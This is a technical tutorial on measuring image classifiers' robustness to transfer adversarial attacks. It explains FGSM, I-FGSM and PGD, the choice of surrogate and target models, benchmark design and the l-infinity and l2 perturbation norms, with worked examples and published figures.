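# Evaluating the robustness of image classifiers with transfer attacks: norms, epsilon, test-set size and random seeds

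## What a transfer attack is and what its score measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "washer" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one classifier, the surrogate model, with full access to its parameters. The attacker then submits the changed image to a different classifier, the target model, whose parameters the attacker cannot see. The score is usually a single percentage. Some papers report the transfer success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. Others report target accuracy, the share that the target model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

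Such a percentage depends on the whole experimental set-up, and the attack method is only one part of that. For example, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary attack from 2017, reached an average success rate of 78.5% against standard classifiers. The surrogate was a Swin-B network trained for robustness, and the attack could make changes of up to 16/255 of the pixel range. At a limit of 4/255, the best average among the attacks in the study was 14.3%.

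### What the attacker knows

A neural-network classifier f assigns a probability to every class and returns the class with the highest one. Its loss on an image x with true label y measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is

L(f(x), y) = −log p(y | x)

The loss is about 0.11 when the true class has probability 0.9 and about 2.30 when it has probability 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Both rely on the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each parameter or pixel value. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters, which is why attacks differ so much depending on what the attacker can see.

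In a white-box attack, the attacker computes gradients on the same model that later classifies the image. A query-based attacker can't see the model's parameters but can send it images and refine them using its answers, which may be scores for all classes or only the winning label. A transfer attacker uses neither the target model's gradients nor its answers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) state this threat model strictly in *Defense That Attacks*: the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models, has no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and sends the target no queries during the attack.

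Some well-known work combines queries to the target with a transfer attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained their surrogate on labels obtained by querying the target, MetaMind's online classifier, and then computed adversarial examples on the surrogate. The target misclassified 84.24% of them. This figure is not directly comparable with one from a query-free attack, because training on the target's labels had already made the surrogate more similar to the target.

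Attacks are generally weaker when the attacker has less access to the model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested a robust network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network kept 46% accuracy under the paper's strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

### From one gradient step to many

Write g for the surrogate and f for the target. The attacker looks for the image x′ that solves

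maximise L(g(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

ε (epsilon) is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in the evaluator's chosen norm. The evaluator counts how often the target's prediction f(x′) differs from the true label y. Much of what is odd about transfer results arises because the attacker maximises the surrogate's loss, while the score depends on the target's decision.

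The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole allowance ε in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it from a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The model's output is a weighted sum w·x, so adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. Under the l-infinity norm, no entry of η may exceed ε in size, so the largest increase comes from η = ε·sign(w), which moves every pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the output grows by εmn. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its expected dot product with w is zero.

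A neural network is not linear, but FGSM treats its loss as if it were linear close to x and puts the gradient in the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(g(x), y))

The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry. That is the right thing to do under the l-infinity norm, where each pixel value has its own allowance and moving one takes nothing from the others. (The l2 norm gives all pixels one shared allowance and needs a different update.)

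Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into a loop, now usually called I-FGSM. It starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, takes a smaller step of size α, and recomputes the gradient at each new image:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(g(xₜ), y)) )

Clip projects the image back onto the allowed set. Under l-infinity, this means moving any pixel value more than ε from its clean value to the nearest value within ε. Clip also keeps every value inside the valid pixel range. With both limits, pixel value i stays between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε).

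The table shows the calculation of the third update for three pixel values, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02. The first two updates moved pixels 1 and 2 up both times, and moved pixel 3 down and then up.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Image after two updates | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gradient of the surrogate's loss | 0.0031 | 0.0002 | −0.0450 |
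| Sign | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| After a step of 0.02 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| After projection to within 0.05 of clean | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| After clipping to the range 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Pixel 3's gradient is 225 times as large as pixel 2's, but the step is the same length for both. The perturbation is now +0.05, +0.04 and −0.02, so its l-infinity norm is 0.05, the maximum allowed. FGSM, with the same three signs at the clean image, would have moved the pixels to 0.45, 1.00 and 0.65 in one step.

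PGD uses the same update but usually differs in its starting point. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point within ε of the clean image. Across 100,000 such starts per image, the final losses were close together, which helps a white-box attack, but the final images were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. Two runs can therefore reach nearly the same loss on the surrogate with quite different perturbations, and a target model may classify the two resulting images differently.

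An attack's name does not reliably indicate whether it starts from the clean image or a random point. Awad and colleagues describe a PGD that starts from the clean image, which makes it I-FGSM. The starting point also affects whether the projection is needed. A common step size is α = ε/T for T steps. From a clean start, T steps of that size can never leave the allowed set, so the projection changes nothing. After a random start, or with a larger α, the steps can leave the set, and the projection is needed to bring the image back.

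### Where the observation came from, and why perturbations transfer

Attacks on a stand-in model predate the work on deep networks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described an attacker who does not know the trained classifier but can collect similar data. The attacker trains a surrogate on that data and descends the surrogate's gradient, projecting back whenever the change grows too large. Biggio and colleagues applied this attack to malware in PDF files.

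In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer between neural networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They computed minimal perturbations that made one network misclassify every test image, then tested other networks on the perturbed images. A network of a different shape, trained on the same data, misclassified 26.2% of them, and a network of the same shape, trained on a separate half of the data, misclassified 5.9%. When they enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, those rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the larger size produced error rates under 3%.

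In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between different kinds of classifier on MNIST. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples computed on a logistic regression, while a deep network's error ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the surrogate. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples, which succeed if the target model returns any wrong label, transferred easily. Targeted examples, which must produce a label the attacker chose, almost never transferred until the attack used several surrogates at once.

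Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave much like linear classifiers, and that linear classifiers trained for the same task tend to end up with similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows this for two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s, which have similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples. For large networks the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were nearly orthogonal, though their decision boundaries aligned well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. In support of the linear account, Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating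 Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, removed the non-linear units from the last blocks of a surrogate, and I-FGSM's success on one CIFAR-10 target rose from 64.3% to 76.7%, and to 91.4% with the best amount of retraining. This shows that a more linear surrogate gives more useful gradients, but not that ordinary networks are linear.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer an explanation of transfer that does not depend on linearity. They perturbed training images until a standard classifier assigned each one to some other class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a human, but the new network did well on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see.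 Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, and a perturbation that alters those patterns will affect both models. The explanation is probably incomplete, since Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that use no such patterns, and Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues constructed cases in which transfer does not occur in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). It is still useful to an evaluator because it implies that transfer depends on what the particular surrogate and target have both learned.

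### Ranking attacks and ranking models

People run transfer evaluations to find out either which attack method transfers best to a fixed set of models or which model best resists a fixed attack. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) is typical of the first kind, comparing a new method with earlier ones on 1,000 images and eight pre-trained networks.

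In a ranking of attacks, a target's ordinary mistakes do limited harm, because they enter every method's score on the same images. All methods need the same epsilon, the same images and comparable computation, and there must be enough images and attack seeds (the random seeds that fix an attack's starting point and augmentations) to separate methods with similar scores. Even then, the ranking may hold only for the models tested. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on the network ResNet-50. Against ResNet-50 itself, FGSM succeeded on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM, its iterative version, on 99.6%. Against Inception-v3, FGSM did better, with 32.8% to I-FGSM's 17.7%. Guo and colleagues found the reverse order for transfer on CIFAR-10. From a VGG-19 surrogate to a wide ResNet at ε = 0.03, FGSM reached 39.5% and I-FGSM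 64.3%. Neither experiment alone shows whether iteration generally helps transfer.

The choice of surrogate can change which models rank as more robust. Awad and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples during training. The adversarially trained targets had higher average accuracy than standard targets against examples from standard surrogates (48.09% versus 32.88%), but lower average accuracy against examples from adversarially trained surrogates (13.16% versus 26.58%). The images were a uniform sample of ImageNet's validation set, so these accuracies include mistakes that the targets would have made without an attack. Those mistakes can't explain the reversal, because they are the same for every surrogate, but they can distort the size of the gap between two targets. A ranking of models therefore depends heavily on the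 choice of surrogates and on clean accuracy, and also on whether epsilon suits all the models compared.

For either purpose, the evaluator has to fix and report:

1. the surrogate models and the target models;
2. the norm that measures the perturbation;
3. epsilon, with its pixel scale;
4. the base attack, its number of steps, its step size and its other settings;
5. the test images, and the rule for counting a success;
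6. the number of test images;
7. the random seeds, and the number of repetitions;
8. the defended models, if any, and what a low success rate on them would establish.

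## Choosing the surrogate and target models

A transfer success rate applies to a specific pair of surrogate and target models, so testing one surrogate on three or four targets covers only a few of the many possible pairs. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) covers many more. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, is a good starting point for choosing models, though some of its averages need careful interpretation.

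### The TA-Bench model matrix

TA-Bench has ten ImageNet classifiers with public weights. Five are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image: ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B. Four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another: ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B. The tenth, MLP-Mixer-B, uses neither method. Each model serves as the surrogate once, with the other nine as its targets, so testing one attack method gives 90 target accuracies. The attacks start from 5,000 images that all ten models classify correctly, and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Li and colleagues also tested the 90 surrogate-target pairs under the l2 norm. They assumed that the attacker knows the target's training data but nothing else about the target.

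Write acc(s, t) for the accuracy of target t on adversarial examples computed on surrogate s. Li and colleagues summarise the matrix with four figures:

AA(s) = average of acc(s, t) over the nine targets t ≠ s

AAA = average of AA(s) over the ten surrogates

BAA = lowest AA(s) over the ten surrogates

WAA = highest AA(s) over the ten surrogates

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so BAA is the lowest accuracy. For the strongest combination of standard techniques that Li and colleagues found, AAA was 42.42%, BAA was 32.74% (with ViT-B as surrogate) and WAA was 58.62% (with Inception v3). Changing the surrogate moved accuracy by up to 26 points, while adding ILA++, a method that works on a network's intermediate features, lowered AAA by less than one point, to 41.50%.

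Some cells of the matrix are empty because some attacks need a particular kind of surrogate. SGM gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through a network's skip connections, so it can't use VGG-19, which has none. PNA and SE work only on transformer-like models. Averaging an attack's results over whichever surrogates it supports can make it look stronger than it is, so a fair comparison of two attacks uses only the surrogates that both support.

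### Why older convolutional networks are not enough

Many earlier papers tested only ResNets, VGG networks and Inceptions. The next table gives the target models' accuracy (%) when SGM is added to the strong combination above, for two surrogates.

| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 30.00 |
| VGG-19 | 2.72 | 28.32 |
| Inception v3 | 7.92 | 36.40 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42 | 37.24 |
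| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52 | 33.66 |
| ViT-B | 48.32 | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.64 | 28.76 |
| BEiT-B | 36.82 | 15.60 |
| Swin-B | 47.66 | 23.26 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.70 | 25.92 |
| Average of nine targets | 31.97 | 28.80 |
| Highest single target | 48.32 | 37.24 |

On the full set of target models, ViT-B is the better surrogate in both summary rows. An evaluator who had tested only VGG-19 and Inception v3 would have confidently concluded that ResNet-50 was better, because the average accuracy of those two models was 5.3% under attacks from ResNet-50 and 32.4% under attacks from ViT-B.

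The averages in the table exaggerate ViT-B's lead, however, because they cover different targets. No surrogate counts as its own target, so the average for ResNet-50 includes ViT-B as a target and the average for ViT-B does not. On the eight targets they share, average accuracy is 29.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 28.6% with ViT-B, which narrows the gap from 3.2 points to 1.3. Better evidence for ViT-B comes from a further 15 targets, the same for both surrogates, where average accuracy was 49.87% with ResNet-50 and 39.80% with ViT-B. But this advantage depends on the rest of the attack. When Li and colleagues added SGM to plain I-FGSM instead, ResNet-50 was clearly the better surrogate, with an average accuracy of 72.56% compared with 85.72% for ViT-B.

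The choice of targets can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as their default surrogate. The attacks they tested included RAP and VMI-FGSM, which both change how I-FGSM computes its gradient. Against three older convolutional networks, RAP's success rate averaged 78.9% and VMI-FGSM's 65.0%. Against four transformers, VMI-FGSM did better, averaging 46.7% to RAP's 43.1%.

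Their results also show why the average should exclude the surrogate. The published averages, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, include success on the surrogate itself, ResNet-50, which is a white-box result. Without that result, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. I-FGSM's near-perfect score on ResNet-50 had hidden most of its weakness in transfer.

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 79.6% of images, VGG-19 on 72.7%, Inception v3 on 43.6% and ViT-B on 21.2%. ViT-B's figure includes the 5.3% of images it misclassified before any attack. Across the paper's 23 transfer attacks, using ViT-B as the target gave about as much protection as the fourth-best of nine defences. The asymmetry between CNNs and vision transformers has persisted with more recent attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025)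 reports that every method it tested transferred much less well from Inception v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the other direction.

### Shared backbones and shared training

A diverse set of models needs to vary in training as well as architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in how they were trained. In TA-Bench, the transformer attack SE lowered average target accuracy to 35.93% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 24.70% with BEiT-B and 18.61% with DeiT-B. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, likewise found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy.

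The largest recent test of this kind comes from a related task, telling real images from fakes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 60 detectors, giving 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. Transfer increased when the two models shared a backbone (the large pre-trained network inside the detector) or training data. The exact backbone mattered more for one attack, while the pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A low success rate from one surrogate, or an average over many unlike pairs, could hide a weakness that a different surrogate exposed.

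Averaging over surrogates hides such a weakness. In the table above, Swin-B keeps 47.66% accuracy against attacks from one surrogate and 23.26% against attacks from the other. The average, 35.46%, is a fair summary for comparing attacks, but the 23.26% matters more for deciding whether Swin-B is safe to deploy, because a real attacker may have the more effective surrogate.

Newer backbones can also be hard to attack but useful as surrogates. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on synthetic-image detectors built on Swin and on two large networks with general-purpose pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2. Attacks succeeded only 8% to 10% of the time when DINOv2 was the target, but when it was the surrogate, they succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin. A model's resistance as a target therefore doesn't show how useful it is as a surrogate. These percentages do not carry over to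 ImageNet models, which have far more classes, but the asymmetry might, so an evaluation should test each model in both roles.

Adversarially trained models belong in a separate group, both as surrogates and as targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on these models transfer better than those computed on standard models.

### Let each target preprocess its own input

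A deployed classifier usually preprocesses an image before passing it to its network. The standard ResNet-50 pipeline resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation and keeps the central 224 by 224. Both steps damage a perturbation. Interpolation replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so adjacent changes of +ε and −ε partly cancel out. The crop discards 1 − (224/256)², or 23%, of the image area, along with any perturbation there.

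Li and colleagues found that earlier evaluations often skipped the target models' own preprocessing and fed them the adversarial image directly or after only resizing it. In their test with I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50, average target accuracy was 86.16% without this preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The error rate therefore fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, so about 12% of the apparent successes disappeared. They saw similar effects with other surrogates and attacks.

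The attacker in TA-Bench does not know what preprocessing the target uses, so the evaluator must not build the target's resize and crop into the attack. For the surrogate, Li and colleagues recommend resizing the image to the model's default size without cropping. Cropping would give the border pixels zero gradient, so the attack would leave them almost unchanged even when the target uses them.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, resized and cropped the clean images before attacking them, then fed the results to the target with no further processing, because they class input preprocessing as a defence. This is a defensible way to compare attacks, but it probably overstates how well they would work against the same classifiers when deployed. Success rates from the two benchmarks should not appear side by side without a note on this difference.

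### Several surrogates, and queries to the target

An attacker can also use several surrogates at once, by maximising a weighted sum of their losses:

maximise w₁L(g₁(x′), y) + … + wₘL(gₘ(x′), y), subject to the usual limit on x′

Here g₁ to gₘ are the surrogates, and the weights w add up to one. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested an attack that uses only a few surrogates at each step, for example a new pair from a pool of 20 at each of ten steps. A more diverse pool generally gave better transfer. Success rose steadily as the pool grew to about 20 models, and more slowly after that. The size and make-up of the pool therefore have to be the same for every attack in a comparison.

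Some ensemble attacks also send the target a few queries and use the answers to adjust the weights. Their developers have reported high success rates. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier tests were too easy. Those tests used 3 to 20 surrogates, often ones that resembled the target. TransferBench re-ran such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In its homogeneous scenario, the surrogates come from the target's family of architectures. In its heterogeneous scenario, they come from other families, and a third scenario uses robust targets.

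Attacks often succeeded when the surrogates and target came from the same model family, but success fell sharply when they came from different families. Brau and colleagues conclude that the similarity between surrogates and target, more than the attack's design, explains most of the gains reported in earlier papers. Adjusting the surrogates' weights never beat the simplest baseline, which weights them equally. It even did worse than using the queries only to check whether an attempt had worked and trying again if it had not.

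An attack that may check its result ten times gets ten attempts per image. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the attack would succeed on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of images within ten attempts. Attempts on one image are not independent, so the real gain is smaller, but a success rate with queries is still not comparable with one from a single attempt. The finding is also limited to adjusting the weights of fixed surrogates, and does not cover training a surrogate on the target's outputs, which is how Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked MetaMind's classifier.

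### Commercial services as targets

Public ImageNet models were trained on the same data, which makes transfer between them easier than an outside attacker might find it in practice. A commercial image-recognition service is a more realistic target because its architecture, training data and preprocessing are secret, but attacks on it are much harder to score.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four leading cloud platforms in 180 settings, with 200 starting images in each. The settings varied the surrogate (ResNets of three depths, VGG networks and Inception), its training and the attack algorithm. The researchers found the platforms' labels ambiguous in two ways. A platform may return several labels at once, such as "cat" at 91% and "computer keyboard" at 89% for a picture that contains both. It may also use different names from ImageNet's, such as "sports"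 or "player" for a baseball.

Mao and colleagues dealt with the first problem by setting a confidence threshold for each platform, chosen on unperturbed images to remove most of the surplus labels without losing the correct ones. For the second problem, they built a dictionary of equivalent labels by hand from each platform's output on unperturbed images. They counted an adversarial example as misclassified only if the output contained no equivalent of the true label. The dictionary is broad, accepting "Motor", "Van" and "Car", among others, for "engine", so some real failures may have counted as correct.

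By this rule, the misclassification rate on object recognition ranged from 6% to 23% when the attacker chose settings at random. Several laboratory findings about surrogates did not hold. The surrogate architectures transferred about equally well, and greater depth did not consistently help. VGG-16 did better than the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13, but also better than the deeper VGG-19. Single-step FGSM transferred better than PGD. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the surrogate that works best in tests on public models will also work best against a service.

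Zhao and colleagues used a simpler rule when they tested Google Cloud Vision. They counted an attack as successful whenever the service's top label differed between the original and adversarial images. Clean accuracy is then 100% by definition. With 100 images per attack and a perturbation limit of 16/255, success rates ranged from 55% for PGD to 94% for GAPF, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations.

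These rates are far above those of Mao and colleagues, but the scoring rules and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Under the simpler rule, a change from "dog" to "terrier" would count as a success, although both labels may be right. Zhao and colleagues warn that the Google figures are not comparable with those for ImageNet models. A useful control would be to send the service the same images with random noise of the same size. If the top label changed on 30% of them, random noise could account for much of an attack's 55% success rate.

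Results on a commercial service are best reported separately from those for the main model set, along with the test date, the scoring rule, any threshold and dictionary, and the result of such a control. The provider can replace the model at any time, and then nobody can repeat the test.

### Keeping tuning targets apart from test targets

Most transfer attacks have settings to tune, and the natural choice is whichever values transfer best. If the tuning targets are also the test targets, the attacker has in effect used feedback from models that were supposed to be unseen. Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 images separate from the test images, with the ten main models as targets, then tested it on those ten and on 15 further models not used in tuning. The table gives average target accuracy, in per cent, for their strong combination of standard techniques, which they had selected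 for its low AAA on the ten main models.

| Surrogate | Nine other main models | Fifteen held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.70 | 52.38 |
| VGG-19 | 48.33 | 57.09 |
| Inception v3 | 58.62 | 69.70 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 52.98 | 55.51 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.64 | 42.48 |
| ViT-B | 32.74 | 42.13 |
| DeiT-B | 36.58 | 48.85 |
| BEiT-B | 33.72 | 42.27 |
| Swin-B | 45.24 | 48.68 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 46.60 | 67.43 |
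| Average (AAA) | 42.42 | 52.65 |

The attack is about ten points weaker on the held-out models. Selection on the main models can explain only part of that gap, because many of the held-out models are larger and probably harder to fool. Plain I-FGSM, which had nothing to tune, also did worse on them, with AAA rising from 91.58% to 93.36%. These data are not enough to determine precisely how much each cause contributes.

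Most of the broad conclusions also applied to the held-out target models, but the top of the ranking changed. SE with DeiT-B as the surrogate had been the best option on the main models, with an average target accuracy of 18.61%, but it came fifth on the held-out models, at 36.42%. The best option there was the linear-backpropagation attack of Guo and colleagues with ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, at 30.81%.

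The held-out set is also less independent than it could be, because ViT-L, DeiT-L, BEiT-L, Swin V2-L and ConvNeXt V2-L are larger or later relatives of the tuning models. A stricter split would place each model family entirely in either the tuning set or the held-out set.

Computing time is a reason to limit the number of surrogates, but hardly ever the number of targets. Attacking 5,000 images for 100 steps on each of ten surrogates takes 5 million gradient computations. Testing the resulting 50,000 images on another target takes only one prediction per image.

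A workable procedure, based on these results, is as follows.

1. List candidate models with their exact public weights, and group them by architecture, training method and pretraining data. Include older convolutional networks, a modern one such as ConvNeXt, and several transformers, at least one of them with large-scale general pretraining.
2. Before running any attack, assign whole groups either to tuning or to testing. Put adversarially trained models in a group of their own.
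3. Choose at least one convolutional and one transformer surrogate from the tuning groups. For ensemble attacks, fix one pool for all methods, and test it both on targets related to the pool and on unrelated ones.
4. Tune every attack on the tuning targets only, with images that will not appear in the test. Then freeze the settings.
5. Run the frozen attacks once on the test targets, with each target's own preprocessing. If the results prompt a change to an attack, those targets have become tuning targets, and the final test needs new ones.
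6. Publish the full matrix of surrogates and targets, leaving out the cells where they are the same model. To rank attacks, average over cells that all the attacks share. To judge a single target, give its lowest accuracy over all surrogates as well as the average.

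## Choosing between the l-infinity and l2 norms

The norm measures the size of a perturbation, and epsilon limits that size. Most transfer evaluations use the l-infinity norm, and some use l2. The choice determines which perturbations are allowed and how the attack updates the image at each step, and it can change which attack performs best.

### What each norm allows

Write δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. It has d entries, one for each pixel value, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The two norms are

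‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)

The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest change to a pixel value, while every change adds to the l2 norm. The table shows how an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and an l2 limit of 0.08 apply to an image with four pixel values.

| Perturbation | l-infinity | l2 | Allowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.100 | l-infinity only |
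| (0.08, 0, 0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.080 | l2 only |
| (0.05, −0.05, 0.02, 0) | 0.05 | 0.073 | both |
| (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.104 | neither |

An l-infinity limit lets an attack change every pixel value slightly. An l2 limit also lets it change a few values strongly, as long as it barely changes the rest.

### The l2 step and projection

Let v be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the current image. A small step η raises the loss by about v·η. If no entry of η may exceed α in absolute value, the best step is α·sign(v), as in FGSM. If instead the l2 length of η may not exceed α, the best step is α·v/‖v‖₂, which points along the gradient, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

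| | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | α · sign(v) | α · v / ‖v‖₂ |
| Projection | Move each entry of δ to the nearest value between −ε and ε | Multiply the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε |

In both cases the attack then clips the image to the range 0 to 1. Clipping can only move a pixel value towards its clean value, so it never increases either norm.

The earlier three-pixel I-FGSM example illustrates the difference. The next table shows its third step under l2 instead of l-infinity, with the same gradient, α = 0.02 and an l2 limit of 0.06.

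| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation after two updates | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0000 |
| Gradient of the surrogate's loss | 0.0031 | 0.0002 | −0.0450 |
| l2 step of length 0.02 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 | −0.0200 |
| Perturbation after the step | 0.0414 | 0.0401 | −0.0200 |
| After scaling to an l2 length of 0.06 | 0.0407 | 0.0395 | −0.0196 |

The sign step moved all three values by 0.02. The l2 step almost entirely affects pixel 3, which has by far the largest gradient. The perturbation then has an l2 norm of 0.061, which exceeds the limit, so the projection shrinks every entry by about 1.6%. Pixel 2 ends up with a smaller change than it had before because the l2 limit applies to all the pixels together.

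### Converting between the norms

If no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, each squared entry is at most ε², and the sum of d of them is at most dε². Taking the square root gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d

A perturbation reaches this bound only if it moves every pixel value by exactly ε. A 224 by 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore allows an l2 norm of up to 388 × 8/255, or about 12.2.

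Conversely, an l2 norm of 5 spread evenly over the same image changes each value by 5/388, or about 3.3/255. The attack could instead change about 17% of the values by 8/255 and leave the rest unchanged, or switch 25 values from 0 to 1, since √25 = 5. The last of these perturbations far exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8/255. Each limit allows perturbations that the other forbids, so l-infinity 8/255 and l2 5 set the attacker different tasks.

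The conversion also depends on image size. An l2 budget of 5 averages about 2.5/255 per value on a 299 by 299 image and 23/255 on a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image. An l2 budget is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also gives the image size and pixel scale.

Published l2 budgets vary widely. Li and colleagues used 5 in TA-Bench. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 15, 10 and 5. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) set the budget at 10√d on the 0 to 255 scale. This is an average of 10/255 per value at any image size, or an l2 norm of about 15 at 224 by 224.

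The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that no l2 budget is equal in practical difficulty to a given l-infinity budget. They attacked ten ImageNet models using a ResNet-50 surrogate, with plain I-FGSM and with I-FGSM followed by ILA++, the intermediate-feature method. The table gives average transfer success rates.

| Limit | I-FGSM (%) | I-FGSM with ILA++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | 27.46 | 63.38 |
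| l2 5 | 26.16 | 46.26 |
| l2 10 | 52.06 | 74.78 |
| l-infinity 16/255 | 48.35 | 88.57 |
| l2 15 | 68.27 | 87.66 |

An l2 budget of 5 looks equivalent to an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for plain I-FGSM, but I-FGSM with ILA++ does 17 points worse under the l2 budget. At the larger budgets, l2 15 matches l-infinity 16/255 for I-FGSM with ILA++, while plain I-FGSM does 20 points better under l2.

### The same attacks under both norms

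TA-Bench has the broadest comparison of the two norms. Li and colleagues ran 100 steps under both norms, with a step size of 1/255 for l-infinity and 1 for l2. The table gives target accuracy (%) averaged over all surrogates and their targets. NAA and FIA disrupt the intermediate features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, and LinBP is the linear-backpropagation attack.

| Attack | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 5 |
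|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | 91.58 | 92.61 |
| I-FGSM with NAA | 72.65 | 82.00 |
| I-FGSM with ILA++ | 79.85 | 89.08 |
| I-FGSM with FIA | 80.07 | 85.33 |
| I-FGSM with LinBP | 90.87 | 93.63 |
| Strongest combination of standard techniques | 42.42 | 55.46 |
| Strongest combination with ILA++ | 41.50 | 60.64 |

Plain I-FGSM again scores almost the same under both limits, while the strongest combination loses 13 points under l2. Most of that loss probably comes from the smaller budget rather than the l2 norm. The loss also varies with the surrogate, from about 7 points with ResNet-50 to 23 with EfficientNetV2-M.

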